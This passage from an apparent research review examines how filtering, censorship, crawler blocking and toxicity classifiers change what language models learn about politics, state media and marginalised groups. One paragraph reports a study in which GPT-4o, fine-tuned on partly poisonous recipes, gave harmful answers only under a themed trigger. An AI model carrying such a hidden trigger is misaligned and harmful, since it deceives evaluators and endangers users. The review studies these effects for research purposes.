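| Narrow data | Mixed with | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Trump-style excerpts | An equal share of excerpts in the original wording | A smaller authoritarian shift |
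| Left-leaning economics answers | An equal number of general assistant answers | About half the shift, significant on all 10 other subjects |
| Right-leaning economics answers | An equal number of general assistant answers | A significant shift on 2 of 10 other subjects |
| Partisan answers on gender and sexuality | About 50 times as many general instructions | Substantial shifts on other topics |
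| Feedback mainly from one party | An equal amount of feedback from the whole population | Different answers on 16.9% of questions, down from 31.9% |

Diluting ideological training data with other text usually weakens its effect, but the amount of added text does not predict by how much. Right-leaning economics answers produced almost no shift when they made up half the data, while the partisan gender answers in the 2024 study by Chen and colleagues still had an effect at about 2 percent of the data. Graham and colleagues suggest that right-leaning training fades faster because it works against GPT-4.1's existing left lean. The added text may not be neutral. In the gender experiment, the general instructions moved the model left even on their own.

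Dilution can also hide an effect from ordinary tests. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20 percent of which were poisonous. The model gave no harmful answers to general questions. When they gave the same questions a maritime theme, which was related to the training data, the model gave harmful answers to three of them between 1.4 and 8.7 percent of the time. Political effects might behave the same way. A model could seem balanced when a user asks about immigration in neutral terms, but write like a committed partisan when the prompt uses a forum's slang.

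### From fine-tuning to filtering

These studies show that a model can carry a political outlook from one subject to another, which is one way substitution could happen. None of them removed text from a pretraining corpus, so they do not show how large the effect would be after filtering. They probably exaggerate it, like other experiments that add text at the end of training.

Inference should matter most for small communities and obscure subjects, where little direct text survives. In the earlier example, half the writers wanted lower taxes. If a developer removed a low-tax forum and that share fell to 30 percent, the expected support for less immigration would fall from 55 to 45 percent, although the filter had not targeted immigration. But a real corpus would still contain many posts about immigration itself, and a model trained on those has little reason to guess from views on tax.

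The type of filter also affects what a model can infer. A word blocklist aimed at slurs against immigrants might delete a forum's posts about immigration but leave its posts about taxes, and the model could infer the forum's views on immigration from those. A site blocklist would remove both sets of posts. In either case, the model can link the two subjects only if some of the remaining text connects them, such as news reports about what the forum's members believe.

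An inferred opinion may also be more stereotyped than the text it replaces. Political scientists have long found that most people's opinions are only loosely connected, so someone who wants less immigration may also want higher taxes on the rich. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) reviews evidence that models imitating survey respondents overstate these connections. A model that fills a gap this way might attribute a full set of conservative views to every opponent of immigration, even the members of the deleted forum who had argued for a bigger welfare state.

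A model may infer a group's opinions on a missing subject from what its members wrote about other subjects. Researchers could test this by training two models from scratch, as others have done with data that excluded text about AI. One model's training data would omit only a forum's posts about immigration, and the other's would omit everything the forum's members wrote. The researchers would then give both models the opening of a member's post about taxes and have them continue it with that person's view on immigration. If only the first model's continuations resembled the deleted immigration posts, the surviving posts on other subjects would be the likely reason.

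## What fills the gap when governments or publishers withdraw a source?

When a government blocks a website or a publisher bars AI companies' crawlers, researchers can look at what replaced the missing text, much as they would in a removal experiment. These cases are less controlled than a real experiment because a government that blocks one source usually promotes another.

### Chinese Wikipedia and Baidu Baike

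The Chinese government blocked Chinese-language Wikipedia on and off from the site's early years, and has blocked it completely since May 2015. *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (Yang and Roberts, 2021) cites an estimate that the 2015 block reduced the site's traffic by about three million page views a day. After a block in 2005, even editors outside China contributed less, because they had fewer readers.

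Instead of Chinese Wikipedia, most readers in mainland China use Baidu Baike, an online encyclopedia from the search company Baidu. By 2019 it had 16 million entries, about 16 times as many as Chinese Wikipedia. Baidu reviews every edit before publishing it and requires editors to register their real names. On sensitive subjects it accepts only government media as sources. When Yang and Roberts tried to create an entry on the "June Fourth Movement", the Tiananmen protests of 1989, the site returned an error.

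They compared word embeddings trained on the two encyclopedias. A word embedding represents each word as a list of numbers (300 in this case), and words that often occur together get similar lists. The technique is older than today's language models. Researchers treat each list as a direction in space and measure how similar two words are by the cosine of the angle between them. Yang and Roberts scored each word by how much closer it was to positive words than to negative ones:

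association = average similarity to positive words − average similarity to negative words

They used two sets of comparison words. One was based on themes in Communist Party propaganda, with positive words for stability and prosperity and negative words for chaos and decline. The other was a general dictionary of positive and negative terms. The table shows the difference between the encyclopedias in standard deviations, and negative numbers mean Baidu Baike was less favourable. Asterisks mark differences in the direction the researchers expected, with p ≤ 0.05.

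| Subject | Stability against chaos | General positive against negative |
|---|---|---|
| Democracy | −0.50* | −0.56* |
| Freedom | −0.62* | +0.06 |
| Protest and other collective action | −0.66* | −0.09 |
| Historical events involving the Party | +0.14 | +0.27* |
| The Communist Party | +1.05* | +1.39* |
| People the Party praises | +0.59* | +1.17* |
| People the Party denounces | −0.91* | +0.50 |

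Embeddings trained on Baidu Baike placed democracy further from stability and prosperity than embeddings trained on Wikipedia did, and rated it more negatively in general. Freedom was also further from stability and prosperity, but no more negative in general. Historical events such as the Cultural Revolution were slightly more positive in general. Embeddings trained on the *People's Daily* differed from Wikipedia's in much the same way, so on these subjects the replacement encyclopedia resembled the Party's newspaper.

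Unexpectedly, Baidu Baike was more favourable to dissidents than Wikipedia on the general measure. Yang and Roberts suspect that Baidu Baike contains too little about these people for the embeddings to be reliable. Wikipedia is far smaller, yet it had more pages linking to two thirds of the 18 people they checked. This is lost knowledge rather than substitution, and both seem to have occurred in the same corpus.

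Yang and Roberts then tested whether the embeddings affected a practical task. They trained programs to label news headlines as positive or negative, using the same hand-labelled headlines and changing only the embeddings. The test set was about 12,600 headlines containing words from the subjects above. For the best type of program, accuracy was 82.8 percent with the Baidu Baike embeddings and 81.6 percent with the Wikipedia embeddings.

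The programs differed much more in their errors than in their accuracy. With Baidu Baike rather than Wikipedia, all three types of program rated headlines about freedom and collective action more negatively, and headlines about people the Party praises more positively. The difference for headlines about democracy was statistically significant in two of the three types, and headlines about historical events showed no consistent difference. In one headline, Tsai Ing-wen, then Taiwan's president, hoped that Hong Kong could enjoy democracy as Taiwan does. The human labellers and a program using Wikipedia rated it positive, while the same program using Baidu Baike rated it negative.

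The encyclopedias also differ in size, authorship and style, and Yang and Roberts acknowledge that they cannot isolate the effect of censorship. The later experiment with Wikipedia and Grokipedia matched articles by subject, but theirs did not. They measured the effect of choosing one encyclopedia over the other, whereas a developer who crawls the web gets some of both and much other text.

### State-written text across the Chinese web

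Any encyclopedia is a small part of a large web corpus. Waight, Yang and colleagues looked for a larger source in *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, 2026), using the search of CulturaX described earlier. They started with about 530,000 newspaper articles that earlier research had traced to scripts from the central government, and about 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches President Xi Jinping's political thought. They call both "state-coordinated media".

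A document counted as a match if it shared many five-word sequences with one of these articles. To check the method, two research assistants read pairs of documents that only just counted as matches. One judged that 86 percent of the pairs involved copying, and the other 95 percent.

The matches made up 1.64 percent of the Chinese documents, about 41 times as many documents as came from Chinese Wikipedia's own site. This widely quoted comparison is uneven because it counts state wording wherever it appears but Wikipedia's text only on Wikipedia. When the researchers searched for copied Wikipedia text in the same way, the ratio fell to about 12.

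Only 12.2 percent of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. The ten sites with the most matches included a fiction-reading site and the sites of a biotechnology company and a machinery manufacturer. Most matches shared passages of standard official wording rather than whole articles, often on pages that combined text from several places.

A site blocklist would therefore work badly here. Known government and news sites supply 7.6 percent of all the Chinese documents. Blocking them all would still leave about 88 percent of the matches to official phrases in the corpus, and only about one in 38 of the deleted documents would have been a match. These are rough estimates, because the researchers' list of sites is probably incomplete. A developer who used such a list could also lose most of the country's ordinary journalism.

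Censorship also raises the share of state text by deleting other text. As noted earlier, 24 percent of the documents that mention the Party's plenums match state wording. If censors had deleted one unmatched document about plenums for every one that survives, the share without censorship would have been about 14 percent, with no change in what the state published. Researchers cannot measure this part of the effect from the corpus because it does not contain the deleted pages.

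### Training a model on state media

To test whether such text changes a model's answers, Waight and colleagues continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta that had seen very little Chinese. They trained separate copies on three sets of Chinese documents:

- news articles scripted by the government
- other articles from state-controlled newspapers, matched to the scripted ones by broad topic, year and length
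- a random sample of CulturaX, matched by length, from which they had removed anything resembling state-coordinated text

Each copy then received the same post-training in English. The researchers asked every copy 144 questions about China's leaders, institutions and political system. GPT-4o compared each answer with that of a copy that had received only the post-training, and picked the one more favourable to China. A score of 50 percent would mean no change.

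After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the more favourable answer to questions in Chinese almost 80 percent of the time. Training on the other two sets of documents also made its answers more favourable, but by less. Asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the CulturaX version answered that it is. The version trained on unscripted news denied it and described a hybrid system, while the version trained on scripted news called China a democracy.

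If a filter removed every scripted article, a model could still learn about the same events from unscripted articles in the same newspapers. In this experiment, the unscripted articles moved the model in the same direction as the scripted ones, though not as far. The filter would therefore probably weaken the official view in the model's answers without removing it.

The CulturaX version was trained on roughly the text that would remain after a careful filter for state wording, yet it still became more favourable to China than the original model. People who write under censorship may avoid criticism even when they are not copying a script. Ordinary national pride or the model's greater fluency in Chinese could have the same effect, so the experiment does not show that censorship was the cause.

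The effect was strongest in Chinese. It spread to Japanese and, to a lesser extent, Korean, which share some characters with Chinese. English answers changed less. The same pattern appeared in a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B. Post-training Llama 2 in Chinese instead of English weakened the effect.

Like the partisan training experiments described earlier, this one added text instead of removing it. Waight and colleagues present the experiment as evidence of a plausible mechanism and do not claim to have reproduced how companies train commercial models.

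### Commercial models in two languages

Companies do not disclose their training data, so Waight and colleagues looked for indirect signs of state media in commercial models. They gave five GPT and Claude models the first half of phrases typical of state-coordinated text. The models completed between 3 and almost 10 percent of the phrases nearly word for word, which suggests that the phrases were in their training data. The researchers found that these phrases had more possible endings than the ordinary web phrases they used for comparison, so they were probably not easier to guess, even though official language is formulaic.

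They then asked models the same political questions in Chinese and in English. If Chinese answers draw more on Chinese training text, they should be more favourable to the Chinese government. Nine research assistants compared pairs of GPT-3.5's answers, translated into one language to hide which had been in Chinese. They judged the originally Chinese answer more favourable 75.3 percent of the time for questions about China, and 52.8 percent of the time, close to chance, for questions about other countries.

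With a language model as the judge, the figure for questions about China was 68.8 percent for Claude Sonnet, 88.2 percent for the larger Claude Opus, 72.6 percent for GPT-3.5 and 84.0 percent for GPT-4o. The gap also appeared with questions that people had typed into ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites.

To see whether the pattern extends beyond China, the researchers chose 37 countries that are each home to at least 70 percent of their national language's speakers. This limits the influence of other countries' media on text in that language. They put 4,941 prompts about these countries' governments, institutions and leaders to four models, in English and in the national language. In countries with little press freedom, answers in the national language tended to be more favourable than answers in English. In countries with a free press, they differed little from the English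 answers or were more critical.

The pattern did not appear in answers about the United States or China in the same languages, so it does not come from those languages producing warmer answers in general. It mostly held when Spanish or Chinese replaced English as the comparison language.

All these models were old by the time the paper appeared, so Waight and colleagues repeated several of the tests on newer ones for a companion website. Every newer model still gave more favourable answers about China in Chinese than in English. Across 38 countries, press freedom and the favourability of the answers had a correlation of −0.89.

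The repeat also leaves out any question that a model refused in either language. In the original method, a refusal typically lost the comparison to a real answer, according to *Model Audit*, a page on the companion site. A model that refused more often in English could therefore have looked biased in Chinese.

The gap between languages can also understate how favourable a model is to China. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, gave the more favourable answer in Chinese only 59 percent of the time. Its English answers already described China's political system as a "whole-process people's democracy", so there was little room for a gap. Of the models compared, it was the most favourable to China in both languages.

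Only the Llama experiments show cause and effect, and they show the effect of adding text to small models. The comparisons between languages and countries are correlational. Countries that control the press differ from others in many ways, and companies may post-train their models differently in each language. Bladon and Bent found that seven base models were all somewhat more favourable to China in Chinese, which suggests that part of the gap exists before post-training. No one has compared a commercial model with a copy trained without state media. Waight and colleagues reasonably argue that their explanation fits all six of their studies better than any other, but this does not show how much of the gap a filter would close.

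### State media in other languages

A much larger dataset shows where state media could matter most. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) collected 118 million state media articles in 114 languages from FineWeb and FineWeb-2, two open web corpora. Their definition of state media includes independent public broadcasters such as the BBC as well as government-controlled outlets such as Russia's RT. The table gives state media's share of all pages in several languages.

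| Language | Pages from state media | Portion of those from controlled outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% |
| Turkmen | 8.3% | 62.8% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 7.7% | 0% |
| Serbian (Latin script) | 7.0% | 95.5% |
| Khmer | 6.8% | 85.1% |
| Russian | 1.0% | 94.0% |
| Chinese | 0.2% | 74.8% |

Some outlets in a language have no label, and these are not necessarily independent. The label depends on who funds and directs an outlet, not on its politics. The dataset counts American government broadcasters such as Radio Free Asia as state-controlled, so state media in Uyghur may not come from China.

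In languages with little text online, withdrawing one outlet can change the whole corpus. Removing all state media would raise every other source's weight by about 22 percent in Uyghur, compared with 0.2 percent in Chinese. State media's share could be higher on political topics, as it is in CulturaX. A developer who filtered out controlled outlets in Turkmen or Belarusian might be left with little other news in that language.

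The low figure for Chinese shows the weakness of counting by site. Li and colleagues counted only pages on the outlets' own websites. Waight and colleagues searched for copied wording and found a share about eight times as large, although in a different corpus.

State outlets also publish in English for foreign readers, and some governments do so far more than others. In the part of the dataset that Li and colleagues examined closely, Russian-controlled outlets had 215,984 English articles and Ukrainian ones had 4,066. The researchers grouped the facts in these articles into 1,476 topics, more than 1,100 of which contained facts from Russian outlets only. Where both sides covered an event, they often described it differently. A Russian outlet reported that Crimea "rejoined Russia", while a Ukrainian one reported that Russia had annexed it. If independent English-language coverage of a topic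 disappeared, Russian state media would often be a larger remaining source than Ukrainian state media.

Li and colleagues also tested whether state media changes models' answers, but they gave models the articles along with the questions instead of training on them. They asked four models, in the claimants' languages, which country each of 251 disputed territories belongs to. A model's answers differed more between languages when it received articles only from the country whose language the question was in, and became more consistent when it received articles from all the claimants together. This suggests that a rival's account limits the influence of any one government's, though models may respond differently to training text.

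### Publishers that block AI crawlers

Publishers usually block crawlers through robots.txt, a file on a website that lists which pages each crawler may visit. The file cannot stop a crawler from ignoring it, but Common Crawl and most large AI companies say they follow it.

The best-known audit, *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre and colleagues, 2024), examined 14,000 websites used in AI training corpora. It found that from 2023 to 2024, robots.txt restrictions came to cover at least 5 percent of all the text in the web corpus C4 and at least 28 percent of the text from its most important and actively maintained sources. Crawler blocking therefore removes a far larger share of the sources that developers value than of the web as a whole.

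Substitution depends more on which outlets block crawlers than on how many do. In January 2024, *Wired* reported on a survey of 44 leading news sites by the AI-detection company Originality AI. Almost all of them blocked AI crawlers, including the *New York Times* and the *Guardian*, but none of the leading right-wing outlets surveyed, such as Fox News and Breitbart, did. The sample was small, and an outlet can change its robots.txt file in minutes, so the pattern may have changed since.

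Li and colleagues found a similar divide in state media. In FineWeb's English pages, controlled outlets supplied 39 percent of state media pages in 2013 and 93 percent in 2025. The rise came in two jumps with different causes. In 2016, controlled outlets' pages more than doubled while independent outlets' pages held steady. In 2024, independent outlets' pages fell several-fold while controlled outlets' pages changed much less. They attribute the second jump to publishers opting out of crawling.

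That second jump illustrates the reweighting formula in a real corpus. Controlled outlets supplied about 60 percent of these pages before the jump and 93 percent by mid-2025. They could have reached that share without publishing at a higher rate if the number of pages from independent outlets fell to about a tenth of its earlier level.

The figures call for some caution because Li and colleagues inferred the cause from page counts and did not check each outlet's robots.txt file. They also applied the 2025 labels to every year, and those labels class the American government's broadcasters as controlled. With 2022 labels, the share rises from 33 to 82 percent. State media of both kinds makes up only 0.2 to 0.6 percent of English pages in most crawls, and the dataset does not cover private newspapers, which supply most news in countries such as the United States.

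### Has blocking changed models' opinions?

None of these audits measured the opinions of models trained on the remaining text. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (Fan et al., 2025) comes closest, comparing 1.5-billion-parameter models trained with and without text from websites that had opted out of AI crawling. Respecting the opt-outs made almost no difference to the models' general knowledge, but excluding major publishers hurt performance in specialised fields such as biomedicine. The researchers could have asked the same models political questions but tested their knowledge instead, so there is still no direct evidence that blocking changes a model's opinions.

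It is also unclear whether a model's answers would move left or right. In three of the corpora that Ceron and colleagues studied, left-leaning outlets supplied at least 80 percent of the documents from major American news sites. If the split were 80 to 20 and blocking removed two thirds of the left-leaning text but none of the right-leaning text, the left-leaning share would fall to about 57 percent. The news in the corpus would be more balanced, but the model's answers might still move to the right of an earlier version's.

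Blocked articles partly survive in copies and quotations elsewhere, which could soften the effect. Developers can also keep using pages that crawlers saved before the block, unless they delete them retroactively, as the developers of Apertus do. FineWeb includes snapshots going back to 2013. Summing Li and colleagues' counts for each country gives independent outlets about 40 percent of the English state media pages across all the snapshots, compared with 6 percent in the most recent one. A developer who trains on the whole archive therefore gets a much more even mixture than one who uses only new crawls.

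Licensing can restore a source for particular companies. OpenAI has signed agreements with News Corp, which owns the *Wall Street Journal*, and with the German publisher Axel Springer, and the *New York Times* has licensed its articles to Amazon. Publishers rarely disclose how much of the licensed text companies use for pretraining and how much they only display in answers. If companies use some of it for pretraining, blocking will affect developers unequally, because a university group that relies on public crawls would lose a newspaper that a large company can still license.

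Crawls made before a publisher began blocking contain none of its reporting on later events. A model may have been trained on thousands of independent reports about the 2020 American election, but have to learn about a dispute in 2026 mainly from outlets that still admit crawlers and from what other sites repeat. Any substitution effect from blocking should therefore be largest on recent subjects. Researchers could test this by turning off web search and asking models with the same training cutoff about similar events from before and after the blocks. If blocking matters, models trained only on public crawls should follow the outlets that stayed open more closely when asked about the later events, and models trained with licensed news should show a smaller shift.

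## Whose language and identities do filters remove by mistake?

Word lists and toxicity classifiers often remove harmless text that is written in African American English or mentions women, gay people or transgender people. Developers usually wanted to keep this text, unlike governments and publishers, which withdraw text on purpose. The model then has to learn about each group from what outsiders write about it or in imitation of it.

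Researchers have good evidence that many filters remove some groups' text at higher rates than others'. They have weaker evidence, mostly from small models from 2021, that filtering makes models worse at those groups' language. Nobody seems to have tested whether mistaken removals change how a model portrays a group, which is where a substitution effect would appear.

### How the error arises

Many African Americans speak African American English, a variety of English with its own grammar. Speakers may leave out "is", as in "she at the library", or use "be" for habits, as in "he be driving". They also casually use some words that outsiders consider offensive.

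A toxicity classifier learns from examples labelled by people, and the error can start with those labels. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) used a program to estimate how likely each tweet in two large labelled sets was to be in African American English. The higher the estimate, the more likely workers were to have labelled the tweet "offensive" in one set (a correlation of 0.42) or "abusive" in the other (0.35).

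The researchers then trained a classifier on each set. Among tweets that the workers had not labelled offensive, the first classifier marked 46.3 percent of those in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0 percent of those in white-aligned English, the variety most associated with white Americans. The classifier therefore added errors of its own to any bias in the labels. The set's creators had started by searching for terms from a hate speech database, which may have contributed because it would turn up the rudest tweets in a dialect and few ordinary ones.

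Missing context explains part of the bias in the labels. Sap and colleagues asked new workers whether tweets in African American English could offend anyone. Workers who were told nothing about the dialect said yes 42.5 percent of the time. When the instructions named the dialect and linked it to the author's likely race, the figure fell to 33.1 percent, although some workers may simply have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), by some of the same researchers, found that people who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate posts in the dialect as toxic. The raters' own race made no difference. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) found the same bias against the dialect in classifiers trained on five sets of tweets.

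Identity words cause a similar error. Abusive posts often name the group they attack, so a classifier may learn to treat "gay" or "Muslim" as a sign of abuse. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) traces this finding to research from 2018. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) reports that toxic-bert, a widely used classifier, gave a toxicity score of 0.90 to a sentence about a Muslim man pointing a gun at a woman, and 0.68 to the same sentence about a Christian man. A filter that removed everything above 0.7 would delete only the first sentence. Toxic-bert also scored tweets in African American English 1.8 times as high on average as tweets in standard American English, but Ghimire did not check that the two sets were equally harmless.

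### What the C4 blocklist removed

A filter that only matches words against a list can make the same mistake. The developers of the web corpus C4 deleted every page that contained a word from a public list originally made to keep rude suggestions out of a search engine's autocomplete. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared C4 with a version that kept those pages. The list removed about 8 percent of the pages but 21 percent of the text, probably because a long page has more chances to contain a listed word. In a sample of 100,000 deleted pages, only 31 percent were mainly sexual. Others covered science, medicine, law and politics.

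The list deleted 42 percent of pages in African American English and 32 percent of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2 percent of those in white-aligned English. Pages that mentioned sexual orientations were more likely to be deleted than those that mentioned races or ethnic groups. In a small sample of the deleted pages that the researchers read, 22 percent of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36 percent of those mentioning "gay" were harmless, including some about same-sex marriage. So the developers probably intended most of these deletions, but a large minority were mistakes.

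The 42 percent figure is uncertain because Dodge and colleagues used a program trained on tweets to identify the dialect. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) had three native speakers read C4 pages that the same program had picked out. The speakers found features of the dialect in 44.7 percent of the pages the program rated 50 to 60 percent likely to be African American English, but in only 23.0 percent of those it rated above 90 percent. Many of the other pages were lists of search terms and rappers' names. Some of what the blocklist removed as African American English was therefore probably spam, and the removal rate for genuine writing in the dialect could be higher or lower than 42 percent.

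### Different filters remove different people

Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, reviewed 55 technical reports to see which filters developers use, then ran seven of those filters on the same five samples of about 100,000 web pages. Each sample contained about 128,000 mentions of people listed in Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia. The table shows the percentage of mentions that five of the filters removed. "Post-colonial" includes minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans. The last column is calculated from the published counts.

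| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women | Women's share of what remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 21.5% |
| C4 word list (mostly sexual terms) | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% | 21.2% |
| Hatebase word list (slurs) | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.9% | 21.4% |
| Dolma toxicity classifier | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 21.4% |
| Quality filter modelled on Wikipedia | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% | 22.1% |
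| Quality filter modelled on pages linked from Reddit | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% | 24.7% |

The word lists and the toxicity classifier removed text about women at higher rates than text about men of the same origin, but they removed so little that women's share of the text hardly changed. The quality filters removed far more text and raised women's share. A developer who used both kinds of filter could end up with a larger share of text about women than the web contains.

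These figures probably understate the C4 list's effect in practice, because Stranisci and Hardmeier deleted single sentences while C4's developers deleted whole pages. The most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions were removed was pornographic actor, so not every removal was a mistake. Because the study covers only people with database entries, it provides little evidence about text by or about ordinary people.

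Quality filters can disadvantage other groups, because they score text by how closely it resembles a chosen model of good writing. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), by Gururangan and others, tested a copy of GPT-3's quality filter on articles from US high school newspapers. The researchers expected schools in wealthier areas to produce text closer to the formal, professional prose that such a filter scores highly. The filter gave higher scores to newspapers from wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas.

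Deas and colleagues found a similar pattern for dialect when they ran 16 language, toxicity and quality filters on web pages in African American English and in white-aligned English. Thirteen of the filters were more likely to remove the pages in African American English. Two of the three exceptions were trained partly on Wikipedia, which is surprising because Wikipedia's prose is mostly white-aligned English.

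A filter can also unintentionally increase a group's presence by a large amount. *AboutMe* (2024) sorts websites by how their owners describe themselves and tracks which sites survive various filters. One very strict filter kept only 22 percent of the sites in a group marked by the words "service" and "cleaning". This was about twice the average survival rate, so the group's share rose from 2.2 to 4.3 percent.

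### The 2026 audit of filters and guardrails

The largest recent audit, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), tested four filters and three guardrails. Guardrails are models that check a chatbot's prompts and answers while it is running. The table shows how often each system flagged sentences that mention different groups.

| System | Cisgender | Transgender | Men | Women |
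|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 word list | 48.5% | 76.8% | 47.3% | 61.4% |
| Hatebase word list | 5.7% | 3.5% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| Dolma toxicity classifier | 23.0% | 20.5% | 23.5% | 25.5% |
| HateBERT toxicity classifier | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Llama Guard (guardrail) | 21.5% | 38.1% | 19.4% | 30.1% |
| MD-Judge (guardrail) | 33.0% | 48.1% | 31.3% | 43.3% |
| Qwen3Guard (guardrail) | 43.6% | 68.3% | 42.1% | 56.5% |

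The C4 list and all three guardrails flagged transgender mentions much more often than cisgender ones. Hatebase flagged cisgender mentions slightly more often because its slurs mostly target other groups, and the two toxicity classifiers flagged both at similar rates. Pretraining filters have different biases, so which groups lose text depends on the filter a developer picks.

Stranisci and colleagues calculated the table's rates from a pool of sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged, so the table does not mean that the C4 list deletes three quarters of everything people write about transgender people. The earlier benchmark found that the same list removed between 1.6 and 4.2 percent of all mentions of people. The description of the pool cannot be quite right, however, because the four filters' rates for cisgender mentions add up to only 77 percent. If every sentence had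 at least one flag, they would add up to at least 100 percent.

Comparing groups within a pool of flagged sentences can also mislead. Suppose the C4 list flags 30 of every 1,000 sentences about one group and 50 of every 1,000 about another, and other filters flag a further 10 about the first group and 50 about the second. The list then accounts for 75 percent of the flagged sentences about the first group and 50 percent of those about the second, although it removes more text about the second. The audit's figures show that a sexual word is usually the reason a filter flags a sentence about transgender people, but not how much more of that text filters remove overall.

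The C4 list flagged 99.3 percent of mentions of Central Americans, while Dolma's classifier flagged 8.1 percent. A rate so close to 100 suggests that most of these mentions came from one type of page, perhaps adult advertising.

To find out how many flags were mistakes, the researchers had two linguistics undergraduates read 500 sentences and decide which to remove. The students would have kept 88.5 percent of the text that filters flagged and 91.3 percent of the text that guardrails flagged. For example, the systems flagged a sentence that praised two queer characters as compelling, but the students would have kept it.

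Those percentages are probably too high for ordinary web text, because the researchers chose many sentences on which the systems disagreed, leaving few clear-cut cases. Two people are also very few for such a subjective task, and they agreed only moderately after allowing for chance (a kappa of 0.46, where 1 is perfect agreement). Other readers, such as parents or transgender people, might draw the line elsewhere.

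The students wanted to keep 54 sentences because they thought removing them would silence a political viewpoint. One of these sentences accused Democrats of using asylum to bring in voters. None of the four filters flagged it, but all three guardrails did. This restrictionist argument would therefore stay in the training data, but the guardrails would flag it if the finished chatbot repeated it. A test of the chatbot's answers might then wrongly blame the pretraining filter for the argument's absence.

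### Do models become worse at the dialect?

In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) tested four ways of making GPT-2 less toxic. They measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text badly. One method multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in white-aligned English and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mention minority identities.

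To test dialect, the researchers used pairs of tweets with the same meaning, so differences in topic could not explain the result. The original GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on the African American English versions. As the researchers increased the strength of another method, the ratio rose to almost 400. People who compared the models' writing also found that quality fell further after prompts in African American English, mainly because the models changed the topic.

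Of the four methods, only further training on nontoxic text resembles filtering a corpus. The others steer or select a model's output. Xu and colleagues blame the biased toxicity labels that all four methods use, and a pretraining filter could use the same labels.

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues came much closer to a removal experiment in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021). They trained models with 1.4 billion parameters from scratch on versions of C4, after deleting every document that Google's Perspective classifier scored above a set limit. The score estimates the probability that a text is toxic. The strictest limit, 0.05, left 22 percent of the documents, so the classifier had rated most of the deleted ones as unlikely to be toxic.

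Filtering raised the models' loss on every kind of text, but more for tweets in African American English than for tweets in white-aligned English. Loss also rose more for text about female actors than for text about male actors, although the unfiltered model had predicted the two almost equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412. Among the ethnic groups, loss rose most for text about Hispanic Americans, which the unfiltered model had predicted best.

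This is good evidence that toxicity filtering can make a model worse at a dialect, but it doesn't show how much of the damage comes from mistaken deletions. Welbl and colleagues did not train a model on a random 22 percent of C4 for comparison, and a smaller corpus might by itself hurt rare kinds of text the most. C4's word list had also already filtered the "unfiltered" corpus, so the experiment measured only the additional harm from a second filter.

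Loss also says little about how a model portrays a group. Welbl and colleagues prove this for filters that check a model's output. If such a filter accepts every possible text with a probability of at least ε, it cannot raise the loss per token on a document of n tokens by more than:

maximum increase = −ln(ε) / n

Suppose an output filter accepts all texts except those that mention female actors, of which it accepts only 1 percent. On a 500-token document about an actress, the loss would rise by at most 4.6/500, or about 0.009 per token. That increase is barely noticeable, yet the system would almost never write about actresses. The proof does not cover training filters, but Welbl and colleagues advise the same caution there, because a large change in what a model writes could produce only a small change in loss.

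### Who writes the dialect that survives?

Deas and colleagues measured how much African American English, which they call African American Language, remains in 12 open corpora that models can learn from. It made up between 0.007 and 0.18 percent of documents in most of the corpora, and 0.0009 percent in FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of educational pages.

Blocklists explain only a little of this scarcity. In C4, the dialect made up 0.07 percent of pages with the word list and 0.11 percent, or about one page in 900, without it. Programs that check whether a page is in English also tend to score the dialect lower, and much everyday speech never reaches the public web.

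Much of the African American English that survives filtering may not come from speakers of the dialect. The three native speakers judged that 51 percent of the C4 texts with features of the dialect were unlikely to be written by a native speaker. About 70 percent of those did not seem to have a human author. Others came from companies borrowing the style for marketing ("Ball out by clicking the link below") or from forum users who exaggerated it. Some of these judgements must be wrong, since readers in an earlier study considered 21 percent of genuine texts in the dialect unnatural or not human. But 51 percent is well above that, and the three speakers agreed with one another fairly well.

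Song lyrics are another large source. At least 12 percent of the C4 pages that the program classified as African American English overlap with hip hop lyrics. A model trained on the dialect mainly through lyrics would learn little about how people use it for everyday questions, such as asking about a bus timetable or a rash, even though the rappers may well be native speakers.

These results fit the idea that outsiders' imitations replace a group's own writing. They do not show that filters cause the replacement, though filters could plausibly make it worse. A marketing team imitating a dialect avoids swear words, so its text passes a word list that deletes a real conversation between friends. Suppose native speakers wrote 60 of every 100 texts in the dialect, and the list removed half of theirs but only a tenth of the imitations. Native speakers' share would fall from 60 to about 45 percent.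 Deas and colleagues' 51 percent figure covers only the filtered version of C4, so it cannot confirm such a fall.

The researchers found that the word list changed which version of African American English survives. Leaving out "is" was the most common feature before filtering and became much less common afterward. Some features are more typical of southern or working-class speakers, so a model might learn a narrower form of African American English, which would be a substitution within the dialect.

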